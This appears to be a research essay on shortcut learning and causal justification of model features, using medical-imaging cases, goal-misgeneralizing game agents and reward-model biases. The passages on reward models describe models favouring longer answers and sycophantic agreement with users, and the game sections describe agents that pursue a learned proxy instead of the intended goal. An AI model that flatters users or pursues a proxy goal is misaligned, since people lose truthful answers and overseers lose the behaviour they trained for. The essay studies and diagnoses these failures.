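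This version of the asthma example also shows a weakness in judging features one at a time. The path from asthma to the outcome runs through intensive care, and its unstable arrow is the one from asthma to admission. If the model's inputs also included whether each patient had received intensive care, that path would be blocked, and asthma would no longer carry information about the hospital's admission policy. Whether asthma is a shortcut therefore depends partly on the model's other inputs, which a form with one box per feature would not capture.

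### Predicting a cause from its effects

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, distinguished causal prediction, which predicts an effect from its cause, from anti-causal prediction, which predicts a cause from its effect. Reading handwritten digits is anti-causal because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Such problems are common. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) reports that when researchers began looking for links between causality and changes in data, the classifiers they examined more often seemed to be solving anti-causal problems.

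Castro and colleagues suggest that an image causes its label if editing the image before labelling could have changed the label. Altering a photograph of a mole would not change a biopsy result, so predicting the result from the photograph is anti-causal. It might well change a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" based on the photograph, so predicting that verdict from the same photograph is causal. Labels taken from radiologists' reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the scan.

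The direction matters because it indicates which quantities are likely to survive a move to a new place. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the process turning a cause into its effect does not depend on how common the cause is. The way people draw a 7 should not change because a batch of forms contains more 7s. For a disease Y and a sign X, this means that P(X | Y), the chance of the sign given the disease, can stay fixed while P(Y), the prevalence of the disease, varies. The chance of disease given the sign follows from Bayes' rule,

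P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P(Y) / P(X)

and so it moves with prevalence even when nothing about the disease itself has changed.

### A worked example with three hospitals

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains a model on 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals, A and B. At A, 40% of the patients are ill, and every X-ray carries a small marker. At B, 5% are ill, and none has the marker. At both hospitals, opacity appears in the X-rays of 80% of ill patients and 10% of well ones. The developer then installs the model at hospital C, where 40% of patients are ill, as at A, but the X-rays have no marker, as at B.

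| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker on X-rays | All | None | None |
| Ill patients per 1,000 | 400 | 50 | 400 |
| Ill patients with opacity | 320 | 40 | 320 |
| Well patients with opacity | 60 | 95 | 60 |
| Actual risk with opacity | 84% | 30% | 84% |
| Actual risk without opacity | 13% | 1% | 13% |
| Risk according to the marker | 40% | 5% | 5% |

Predicting risk from the marker gives the correct average at A (40%) and B (5%). At C it gives every patient a 5% risk, although 400 of the 1,000 are ill. No adjustment can fix this, because none of the X-rays at C has a marker, so its absence can't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

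The two detection rates for opacity, 80% and 10%, are the same at A and B. Their ratio is 8, so finding opacity multiplies the odds of illness by eight wherever the patient is. The resulting risk still differs between A and B because the illness is more common at A. The odds at A start at 2 to 3 and rise to 16 to 3, or 84%. At B they start at 1 to 19 and rise to 8 to 19, or 30%. Opacity is reliable despite this difference, because anyone who knows how common the illness is at C can work out the right risk there.

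A real model would probably use both features, and it would still perform badly at C. On a test set from A and B, the best possible model gives a patient with opacity an 84% risk if the marker is present and a 30% risk if it is not. At C it gives every patient with opacity a 30% risk, although the true risk is 84%. If the hospital follows up anyone with a predicted risk above 50%, it follows up nobody. A model trained on opacity alone, using pooled data from A and B, would put the risk at 70%. That is also too low, but the hospital would follow up 380 people, of whom 320 are ill.

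Under Subbaswamy and colleagues' rule, the risk given opacity is also unstable because the prevalence of the disease changes, which agrees with the table. A causal justification for using opacity can support the claim that opacity will keep distinguishing ill patients from well ones, but the claim that a cloudy X-ray means an 84% risk needs separate evidence about prevalence.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, turns this into a general rule about two measures of performance. Discrimination is how well a model separates people who have the outcome from people who don't, and calibration is how closely its predicted risks match what happens. In anti-causal tasks, which include most diagnosis, a change in how common the disease is should leave discrimination alone and upset calibration.

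In causal tasks, such as predicting a heart attack from age and diabetes, the rule is reversed. A well-calibrated risk estimate for a 60-year-old with diabetes should still be accurate at a diabetes clinic. But the model will probably be worse there at separating patients who will have a heart attack from those who won't, because they all have diabetes.

van Amsterdam checked part of this against 1,170 external validations of 342 heart-disease models. Relative changes in discrimination varied about eight times as much for models that forecast an outcome as for models that diagnosed one, as the rule predicts. The evidence is thin, though, since only 11 of the models were diagnostic and there were no figures on calibration. The rule has an awkward consequence for anyone reviewing a model. If both measures stay the same at a new hospital, the likeliest explanation is that the hospital resembles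 the old one, and the test has shown little about robustness.

### When the detection rates move too

The example assumes that opacity appears in 80% of ill patients everywhere, but how often a real sign appears in ill patients can vary between populations. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, in which about one in three showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and a test's detection rates. The share of well people whom a test correctly cleared fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point increase in prevalence. Over the 35-point gap between hospitals A and B, that would be a fall of 3.5 to 17.5 points. The same article describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose equivalent of the factor of 8 above was 17.0 in people with lower systolic blood pressure and 3.8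 in people with higher pressure.

A model can fail even when it relies on a genuine effect of a disease, because places differ in how ill their patients are. Butler and colleagues give the example of weight loss as a sign of lung cancer. If a health service widens its screening, doctors find more cancers early, before the patients have lost much weight. Weight loss is still an effect of the cancer, but a model trained on patients from before the change will now miss more cases. Differences in equipment can also make a model fail. In another of their examples, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital because the monitors there record the same patient differently, and the remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

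Neither failure means the model learned a shortcut in the ordinary sense. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes a general change in conditions, which harms almost any model, from reliance on an accidental regularity in the training data. A drop in accuracy at a new site is a reason to look for a shortcut, but doesn't prove there is one.

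Bellamy and colleagues, however, call their classification qualitative and informal, and give no quantitative definition of a conserved path. If opacity appeared in 70% of ill patients at hospital C instead of 80%, the path would still exist but be weaker. A strict reader could then call opacity a shortcut, and by that standard hardly any medical sign would count as reliable. A workable requirement needs a tolerance, such as the lowest detection rate at which the model would still be worth using.

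A purely statistical definition is more exact but also has a gap. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) treats a feature as spurious if it adds information about the target beyond the core features in training but adds none in deployment. This definition covers hospital C, where the marker is absent, but not a group of hospitals in which only those with few ill patients use the marker. In that group, the marker would still carry information, but it would indicate a lower chance of illness, and a model that relied on it would do more harm than at C.

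### Three hard cases

Yellow-stained fingers are one of van Amsterdam's examples of a feature that shares a cause with the outcome. Smoking stains the fingers and causes lung cancer, so the stains could predict cancer for decades. Like night-time light under clear skies, they are not a shortcut while the causal path is conserved. Decades of accurate predictions would not guarantee that the path stays conserved or identify what could change it, but the causal account identifies a change to watch for. If smokers switched to e-cigarettes, their fingers would become clean while the damage from earlier years remained.

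Bellamy and colleagues note that X-ray machines from different manufacturers leave slightly different signatures in their images, which people cannot see. If one manufacturer's machines happen to serve sicker patients, a model can use the signature to predict illness, as it would a watermark. The definition counts the signature as a shortcut, because its link to illness depends on a purchasing decision that other hospitals will not share. But a developer cannot justify a feature that nobody knows is there, or crop it out like a watermark.

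There is little reason to think such hidden information is rare. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to identify patients' age group, sex and race from chest X-rays. The classifiers scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here the argument depends on Recovery, the premise that someone can find out which features a model uses. A developer who knows which scanner took each image can at least check whether ill and healthy patients went to different machines.

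In the asthma model, the same feature is a shortcut in one deployment and not in another. Someone deciding whom to admit should not rely on the learned link between asthma and survival, but a manager forecasting deaths among patients the same hospital has already admitted can use it safely, as long as the admission policy doesn't change. Similarly, if the developer uses the X-ray model only at hospitals A and B, and neither hospital's patients or X-ray labels change, the marker will still give the right average risk. By Bellamy and colleagues' definition, it is not a shortcut there. The developer would have to name those two hospitals in any justification for the marker, and the justification would no longer hold if either hospital changed its X-ray labels.

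## Known shortcuts, and whether a causal story would have exposed them

Separation holds that shortcut features lack a sound causal account. Under Bellamy and colleagues' definition, a sound account must show that the path from the feature to the target will stay the same when the model is in use. Researchers have documented enough shortcuts in trained models to check Separation. If it is true, a developer required to give a sound account of one of these shortcuts before releasing the model would have been unable to.

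The documented shortcuts fall roughly into three groups: those that sound absurd once someone names them, those with a plausible explanation that is wrong for the way people will use the model, and those that no one has named. One model can rely on features from more than one group.

### Features that sound absurd once named

In 2020 many teams published models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated the kind of dataset used to train these models. It combined 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19, all from one US hospital, with 408 X-rays with COVID-19, collected from journal figures and websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis exactly. The researchers trained one model on this dataset and another on X-rays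 from the Valencia region of Spain, then tested each on the other's data.

The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen well one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports AUCs above 0.99 on new X-rays from the training sources and between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. Nine other network designs showed a similar drop. The gap remained when the researchers relabelled the Spanish X-rays to count only cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

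After seeing this drop, DeGrave and colleagues looked for the feature responsible. Saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the output, often highlighted the small markers that label the patient's left or right side. The researchers then swapped the markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the patient without it and fell about 280-fold for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

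No developer could have explained why the style of a letter in the corner of an X-ray should reveal a lung infection at another hospital. Requiring a causal justification would have stopped these models, but only if someone had noticed that they relied on the letter. That was unlikely, because the teams that built such models typically published only one to three saliency maps, as DeGrave notes. But even without any maps, a reviewer could have seen the danger by asking where the images came from.

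According to DeGrave, investigators have also compared the output of a skin-cancer system approved for use in Europe before and after marking real skin with gentian violet, a surgical dye. The system relied partly on the dye.

A newer example concerns models that answer written questions about medical images. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) reports that standard benchmarks overstate how well these models use the image, because the models can rely on shortcuts in the text. The wording of a question is not a valid basis for diagnosing a scan, so reviewers who required a causal justification would reject this feature too.

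It is harder to judge whether a causal story would have exposed the shortcut in Langosco and colleagues' game-playing agent, which was trained to collect a coin but learned to run to the right-hand end of the level. "It is on the right" is an absurd reason to expect a reward. But before anyone moved the coin, a developer would probably have named it as the agent's goal, since the reward came from the coin and the agent kept reaching it. The developer would then have given a sound causal justification for a feature the agent did not use.

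Moving the coin showed that the agent was ignoring it, but not whether the agent was following a direction or heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent continued through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. The two parts of the agent had learned different features, so naming a single feature would not have correctly described what the agent used.

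The problem could be fixed without answering that question. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin at random within the last fifth of the training levels was enough to make the agent collect coins anywhere.

In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour is a shortcut here only if the developer wanted lines rather than yellow things, and the training data cannot show which the developer wanted. A causal account can help only once the developer has decided.

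### Features with a plausible story

Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert's actions. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate a danger of this with a car that has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It matches recordings of human drivers well, but on the road the light stays off until the model itself brakes. De Haan et al. call this causal misidentification, or causal confusion, because the model treats an effect of braking as its cause.

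Anyone who knows what the light does would reject it. The experiments used the expert's previous action, a cue that is easier to defend. De Haan and colleagues trained models to play simple games and control simulated machines, in some cases displaying the previous action on the screen. All the models predicted the expert's actions on unseen recordings with almost no error. In Pong, the models that could see the previous action predicted the expert's actions better than those that could not, but played worse.

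The same pattern appeared in another team's results from a driving simulator. A model given the car's recent path as well as the current view predicted the expert's driving more accurately than a model given only the current view. When the two models drove, the one given the recent path went just over half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

A developer could easily justify using the driver's previous action as a feature. A driver who is braking usually keeps braking for a moment, so the previous action does help predict the next one. This is true of the recordings, but in use the previous action is the model's own. If the model wrongly fails to brake, that input will lead it to keep going. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread. The weak version of the requirement would allow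 the feature. A reviewer applying the middle version could catch it by asking who will produce the previous action once the model is in control.

de Haan and colleagues also developed a way to check which inputs the expert really responds to. With n possible inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations that might be the true causes, or 1,024 for ten inputs. They trained a single network that could act on any combination, then narrowed down the candidates by letting it act in the environment or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. This is close to the strong version of the requirement, because the account has to pass a test it could fail.

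A model can learn a shortcut even from a feature that really does cause reward. Langosco and colleagues built a maze in which an agent had to collect keys to open chests and received a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. The causal account "keys open chests" was sound and remained true in the new mazes, but collecting another key was no longer always useful. To catch this, the developer's account would have had to specify that keys were scarce.

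The best historical case for the proposal is the pneumonia project of the 1990s, whose models rated asthmatic patients as low risk. Verma and Gill (2021), in lecture slides about the work, give an AUC of 0.86 for the project's neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. No test score exposed the problem. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the pattern was found in a model trained on the same data that used rules anyone could read. The team asked doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real.

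Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, offers another explanation besides the intensive care these patients received: they tended to seek help sooner. The difference matters for a model that helps decide whom to admit. If the model's prediction leads a hospital to withhold treatment, the benefit of that treatment may disappear, but patients who seek help early will probably keep doing so. A reviewer would need to know how much of the association each explanation accounts for, which a plausible story does not establish.

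The team chose logistic regression over the neural network for use on patients, so there is no figure for the network's performance in use. A test at another hospital might well have missed the problem, because doctors there would probably have treated asthmatic patients urgently too. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) lists similar patterns in which chest pain, heart disease and an obstructed airway appear to lower the risk.

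Chest tubes are a similar case. Doctors insert them to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. *“Shortcuts” Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee et al., 2023) describes models that learned to detect the tube and missed collapsed lungs in patients without one. A developer could truthfully say that patients have the tube because their lung collapsed. This justification fails only when someone asks about patients who have not yet been treated, who most need the diagnosis.

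### Reward models and the wrong target

Reward models are a more difficult test of Separation. A reward model scores answers from a language model, and developers use the scores to train the language model to give better ones. They usually train the reward model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has picked the better one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability that someone prefers answer 1 to answer 2:

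P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If two answers are equally good but the longer one scores one point more for its length, the model predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time. Training rewards any feature that makes an answer more likely to be chosen, and reward models often score long answers highly whether or not they are helpful.

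The obvious explanation, that longer answers contain more information, is partly correct. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two attempts to remove the effect of length. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also made the models worse at predicting people's preferences. On prompts for which people wanted the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a test set of real comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Length is therefore a sound feature for some prompts and a shortcut for others, so a reviewer who could only accept or reject it would be wrong about some prompts with either decision.

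Reward models also favour agreement with the user, a tendency called sycophancy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions for which each model gave the correct answer the highest score when the user expressed no opinion. When the prompts included a user's suggestion, all five showed a statistically significant bias towards agreeing with it. The bias was much weaker in the four newer models than in the oldest.

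A developer could also give a sound causal account of why a model relies on agreement with the user. People like answers that match their beliefs, and *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that this match is among the best predictors of which answer they prefer. The link will probably hold for future users too, so agreement is a reliable feature for predicting approval under the conserved-path definition. But developers want answers that are true and useful, and approval is only a proxy for that, so a reviewer would have to question the use of approval as the target as well as the feature.

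*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a case in which naming the features did expose the problem. A reward model with a separate, readable weight for each behaviour on a list was fitted to the preferences of Google's language model Gemma, which had made its choices under Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, meaning that the reward model favoured it. Anyone comparing the sign of the weight with the constitution could see the error, and the remedy was to forbid positive weights on undesirable behaviours. This works only for behaviours on the list, because a bias towards any other behaviour would have no weight to inspect.

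### Features nobody could name

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network in Indiana. The researchers trained a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH and kept Indiana for external validation.

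| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| New X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |
| Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital, ignoring the images | 0.861 |

The model did about as well in Indiana as within either of the hospitals it had trained on. Its score on the pooled data from those two hospitals was high largely because it could tell them apart, and most of the pneumonia cases were at one of them. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the model's score there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

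A further experiment showed that the shortcut could make a model perform worse at an outside hospital even as its score rose at the hospitals it was trained on. Zech and colleagues drew equal numbers of patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between them. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

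Part of the shortcut was a metal token that technicians placed in the corner of the X-ray to mark the patient's side. The token's appearance varied by hospital, and a reviewer would have rejected it as a feature at once. But removing the tokens would not have helped much. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. This might be because hospitals took, processed or compressed their images differently.

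Even obvious differences were easy to miss. Two departments at Mount Sinai used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the X-rays by hand. A reviewer who asked for a causal account of each feature would have received an incomplete list. It would have been more useful to ask whether the model could identify the hospital, and whether pneumonia was more common at one hospital than another.

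The same difficulty arises within one hospital's records. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture, and their model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They then tested the model on groups in which the patients with and without fractures were increasingly similar.

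| What the researchers matched | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also hospital variables, such as scanner and priority of the order | 0.52 |

After full matching, the model performed no better than chance. Other networks trained on the same images could identify the scanner model perfectly and predict, with an AUC of 0.79, whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. It is far from obvious which features of a hip image would indicate priority.

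If someone had named priority as a feature, a developer could have defended it because doctors hurry when they suspect a fracture. They presumably do so at most hospitals, so the path may even be conserved. The model would still have been of little use to a doctor who had ordered the X-ray because of that suspicion. Since the model's prediction would reflect the suspicion, the doctor might count the same evidence twice. A causal justification would need to show that a feature adds information the model's users don't already have, which the conserved-path definition does not require.

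Badgeley and colleagues applied the same test to another team's hip-fracture model, whose AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. They had fewer variables to match, so this is weaker evidence, but it suggests the test can identify good models as well as bad ones.

In a 2024 study, a team led by the surgeon Peter Schilling trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which the images should not reveal (Dartmouth Health, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*). The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans (Health Imaging, *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*). The team attributed the results to confounding variables such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinical sites. When the researchers tried to remove one cue, the models learned another that they had previously ignored.

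Here the target was so implausible that people could tell something was wrong without identifying the feature. Some of the signal may have an ordinary explanation, since a patient's sex can affect both bones and drinking habits. But if the same models had predicted how quickly arthritis would progress, an AUC of 0.73 might have looked like a medical discovery. Asking for a causal account would have caught the beer model because nobody could offer one, but a developer could have justified the arthritis model with a convincing story about cartilage in the joint.

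Newer and larger models still have this problem. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reviews a test of 20 models trained on tissue images. The test used 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres, and several of the models organised them more strongly by medical centre than by biology. When the testers deliberately linked centre to diagnosis, models that had more access to these technical cues made more errors.

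The review also warns that a model may contain information about the hospital without using it to make a diagnosis. In one experiment, a researcher suppressed that information in a pathology model's output. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while that for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Removing most of the hospital's visual signature didn't require anyone to describe it, but someone had to suspect the hospital and record which one each image came from.

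Hiding parts of an image can also expose a shortcut, but only if the shortcut lies outside the area that matters. *Mask of Truth* reports strong evidence of shortcut learning in chest X-rays when researchers masked different regions. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the performance figures showed no sign of shortcut learning. A model can rely on the correct part of the eye and still use the wrong feature there.

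### What exposed the shortcuts

In most of these cases, a test showed that something was wrong before anyone could explain the feature.

| Feature | What first exposed it | Would a demand for a conserved path have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Side markers on COVID-19 X-rays | Testing on another dataset | Yes, if someone had named them |
| Right-hand end of a game level | Moving the coin | Unlikely, because developers would have named the coin |
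| Expert's previous action | Letting the model act | Yes, if the reviewer had asked who would be acting |
| Asthma | Reading the rules of a simpler model | Yes |
| Agreement with the user | Adding the user's opinion to the prompt, or reading the sign of a weight | Only if the reviewer had questioned the target |
| Hospital that took a chest X-ray | Testing at a third hospital system | In part, because much of the signature had no name |
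| Scanner and priority of a hip X-ray | Matching patients with and without fractures | Doubtful, and priority might have passed |
| Whatever linked knee X-rays to beer | Choosing an implausible target | Yes for beer, but probably not for a medical target |

Asthma is the clearest case in which people noticed the shortcut by reading the feature, before any test had failed. That depended on having a second model that people could read, and on someone finding the rule strange enough to question. The sycophancy weight is a similar case, although the designers had chosen the list of behaviours in advance.

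Tests also miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts carry over from one hospital to another. For example, their networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so a model that used either might pass an external test. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. Matching patients works only if someone has recorded the right variables. Some researchers now combine several checks from the start. In *Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs*, Na and Ahn (2026) ran four controls that needed few resources on a model that classifies knee fractures, to separate the contributions of the fracture, the surrounding anatomy, the annotations and the way the archive was assembled.

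In these cases, Separation mostly holds for features that someone has named, as long as the causal account has to cover the people and decisions the model will be used on. The main exceptions are answer length, agreement and priority orders. Separation gives little protection against features that no one has named.

The record is also biased in the proposal's favour. It includes only shortcuts that somebody detected and could describe well enough to publish, so it over-represents the ones people can recognise. In several of the experiments, the researchers had put the shortcut there themselves. Caruana raised the same worry about the pneumonia project, asking what other bad patterns the neural network might have learned that the rule-based model had missed. A causal account would therefore probably catch a smaller share of all the shortcuts in models now in use than of the known ones.

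## Finding which parts of the input a model relies on

The Recovery premise is that developers or auditors can find and name the features a model uses. They usually try to do this with attribution methods, which score each part of an input by its influence on the model's output. The COVID-19 X-ray study used one such method, saliency maps.

### How the scores are computed

Consider a deliberately simple model of the risk that a patient is ill. It has two inputs, each equal to 1 if the X-ray shows it and 0 if not:

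risk score = 2 × opacity + 3 × marker

A gradient saliency map shows, for each input, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Here the rates are 2 for opacity and 3 for the marker. For a photograph, the software computes a rate for every pixel and draws the large ones brightly. Gradients tend to be noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Another variant, Integrated Gradients, adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one.

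Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In Vowels (2022), *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, the players are the model's inputs and the game is prediction. The software adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over every order in which it could have added them:

φ_i = average over all orders of [ f(inputs before i, plus i) − f(inputs before i) ]

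Adding opacity to an X-ray with neither feature raises the model's score by 2, and adding the marker raises it by 3. These amounts are the same in either order, so they are the features' Shapley values. If having both features raised the score by 2 more points, those points would go to whichever feature was added second, and averaging over the two orders would give each feature 1 of them. Ten inputs can be added in 3,628,800 orders, so the software usually estimates the average. It also needs a way to represent an absent pixel, such as replacing it with a constant colour.

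Pixels have little meaning on their own, so a concept-based test scores something a person can name. The best known is TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. The user collects images that contain a concept, such as a marker, and others that don't. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets by the activity they produce inside the network, and its weights define a direction in that activity. The test then measures how the output changes as the activity moves in that direction. If the two inputs of the toy model stand in for its internal activity, the marker's direction is (0, 1) and its score is

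(2, 3) · (0, 1) = 3

TCAV works only if the examples are well chosen. If the X-rays with markers also showed more opacity, the direction would partly represent opacity, and the score would reflect both. DeGrave decided against using TCAV partly because it assumes that a single direction represents each concept well.

All three methods give the marker a score of 3, and none of them uses the patient's true condition. The score would be the same whether a hospital put markers only on the X-rays of ill patients or added them at random. The scores therefore show that the marker affects the model's output, but not what links the marker to illness.

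### Why a score does not measure association

A model can depend heavily on an input that has no association with the target. Suppose a model classifies photographs of cats and dogs, where x₁ is the brightness of a patch where a watermark overlaps the animal, and x₂ is the brightness of the watermark alone. The model can recover the animal's brightness by computing x₁ − x₂. The gradients for x₁ and x₂ then have the same size, although x₂ by itself is useless for telling cats from dogs. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor.

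Suppressors complicate the proposal. A reviewer who asked how the watermark was connected to the animal would find no connection and might reject the watermark, which would make the model worse. The animal and the watermark both affect x₁, so they become linked only when the model uses x₁, just as sunlight and genes become linked when a study includes only people with damaged skin.

An input can also be strongly associated with the target but get a score near zero. Vowels simulated 10,000 cases with eight predictors and an outcome Y. One predictor, X, affected Y through another, D, and had a correlation of 0.92 with Y. A linear regression on all eight predictors gave X a weight of about zero, because D already contained the information X could contribute. X also ranked as unimportant by a neural network's Shapley values. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, relied almost entirely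 on H, an effect of Y that was nearly a copy of it.

Vowels then removed predictors. Without H, the random forest favoured D and a variable called C, which affected Y only through X. Without both H and D, X came out as important in the regression and the neural network, even though neither X nor its relationship to Y had changed.

The low score for X was accurate, since the model largely ignored X. But a reviewer's approval of the high-scoring features applies only to that model. If the developer removes a rejected feature and retrains, the new model may rely on a feature that nobody reviewed because its earlier score was close to zero. The knee X-ray models behaved this way when researchers removed one of their cues.

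### Confirming a suspected shortcut and discovering an unknown one

The proposal requires a developer to justify every feature the model relies on, including those nobody suspected. Meeting this requirement means discovering which features the model uses, rather than only checking for ones an auditor already suspects, such as hospital tags.

In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both tasks on models in which they had planted shortcuts. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset they linked an artefact to one class, for example by pasting a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. The other artefacts were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

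To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the artefact to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on the artefact if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the linked class, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every artefact and class.

They then tried three families of explanation. The first was attribution maps, made by four methods including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and the second was TCAV. The third ranks the training images by how much each one influenced the model's error on a given test image. If the model relies on tags, other tagged X-rays should rank highly when the test X-ray is tagged.

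Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the artefact, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and those above 0.75 as high. The four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on tagged hand X-rays but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

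The saliency maps also gave false positives. When normal models, which ignored the tag, were given tagged hand X-rays, their maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal map for a model that used it. For the dog photographs, they scored 0.73 to 0.81. A bright tag on a saliency map is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag.

To imitate an auditor who doesn't know about the artefact, the researchers compared the flawed and normal models' maps of clean images. The maps differed for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But an auditor usually has no normal model for comparison, and a map of an image without a tag cannot highlight the tag.

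When the researchers tested for each flaw by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes and gave fewer false alarms, but it had difficulty detecting the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, its results for flawed and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. An automatic version, which cuts images into segments and treats these as concepts, isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. Sparse autoencoders are a newer attempt to avoid depending on a user's list of concepts, by looking for features in the network's own activity.

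Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals and left the others uninformed. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
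|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation were somewhat less enthusiastic about flawed models than people who saw only predictions, but their median rating of 3 means they were undecided. Those who saw the most influential training images also gave normal models a median rating of 3. Only the group that received both a warning and TCAV explanations clearly rejected the flawed models.

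Adebayo and colleagues established which models were flawed without using any of these explanations, by adding the artefact to images and counting how many predictions changed. This test is more direct than a saliency map when someone already suspects a particular artefact and can edit it in or out of an image. Attribution methods would be most valuable for suggesting which artefacts to test, but they did worst at this.

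### Attribution maps and salience

In a well-known result from 2019, an attribution method applied to a model that distinguished horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark in the images. The watermark was more common in one class, so researchers took this as evidence that the method had revealed a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the method would have highlighted the watermark even if there had been no shortcut.

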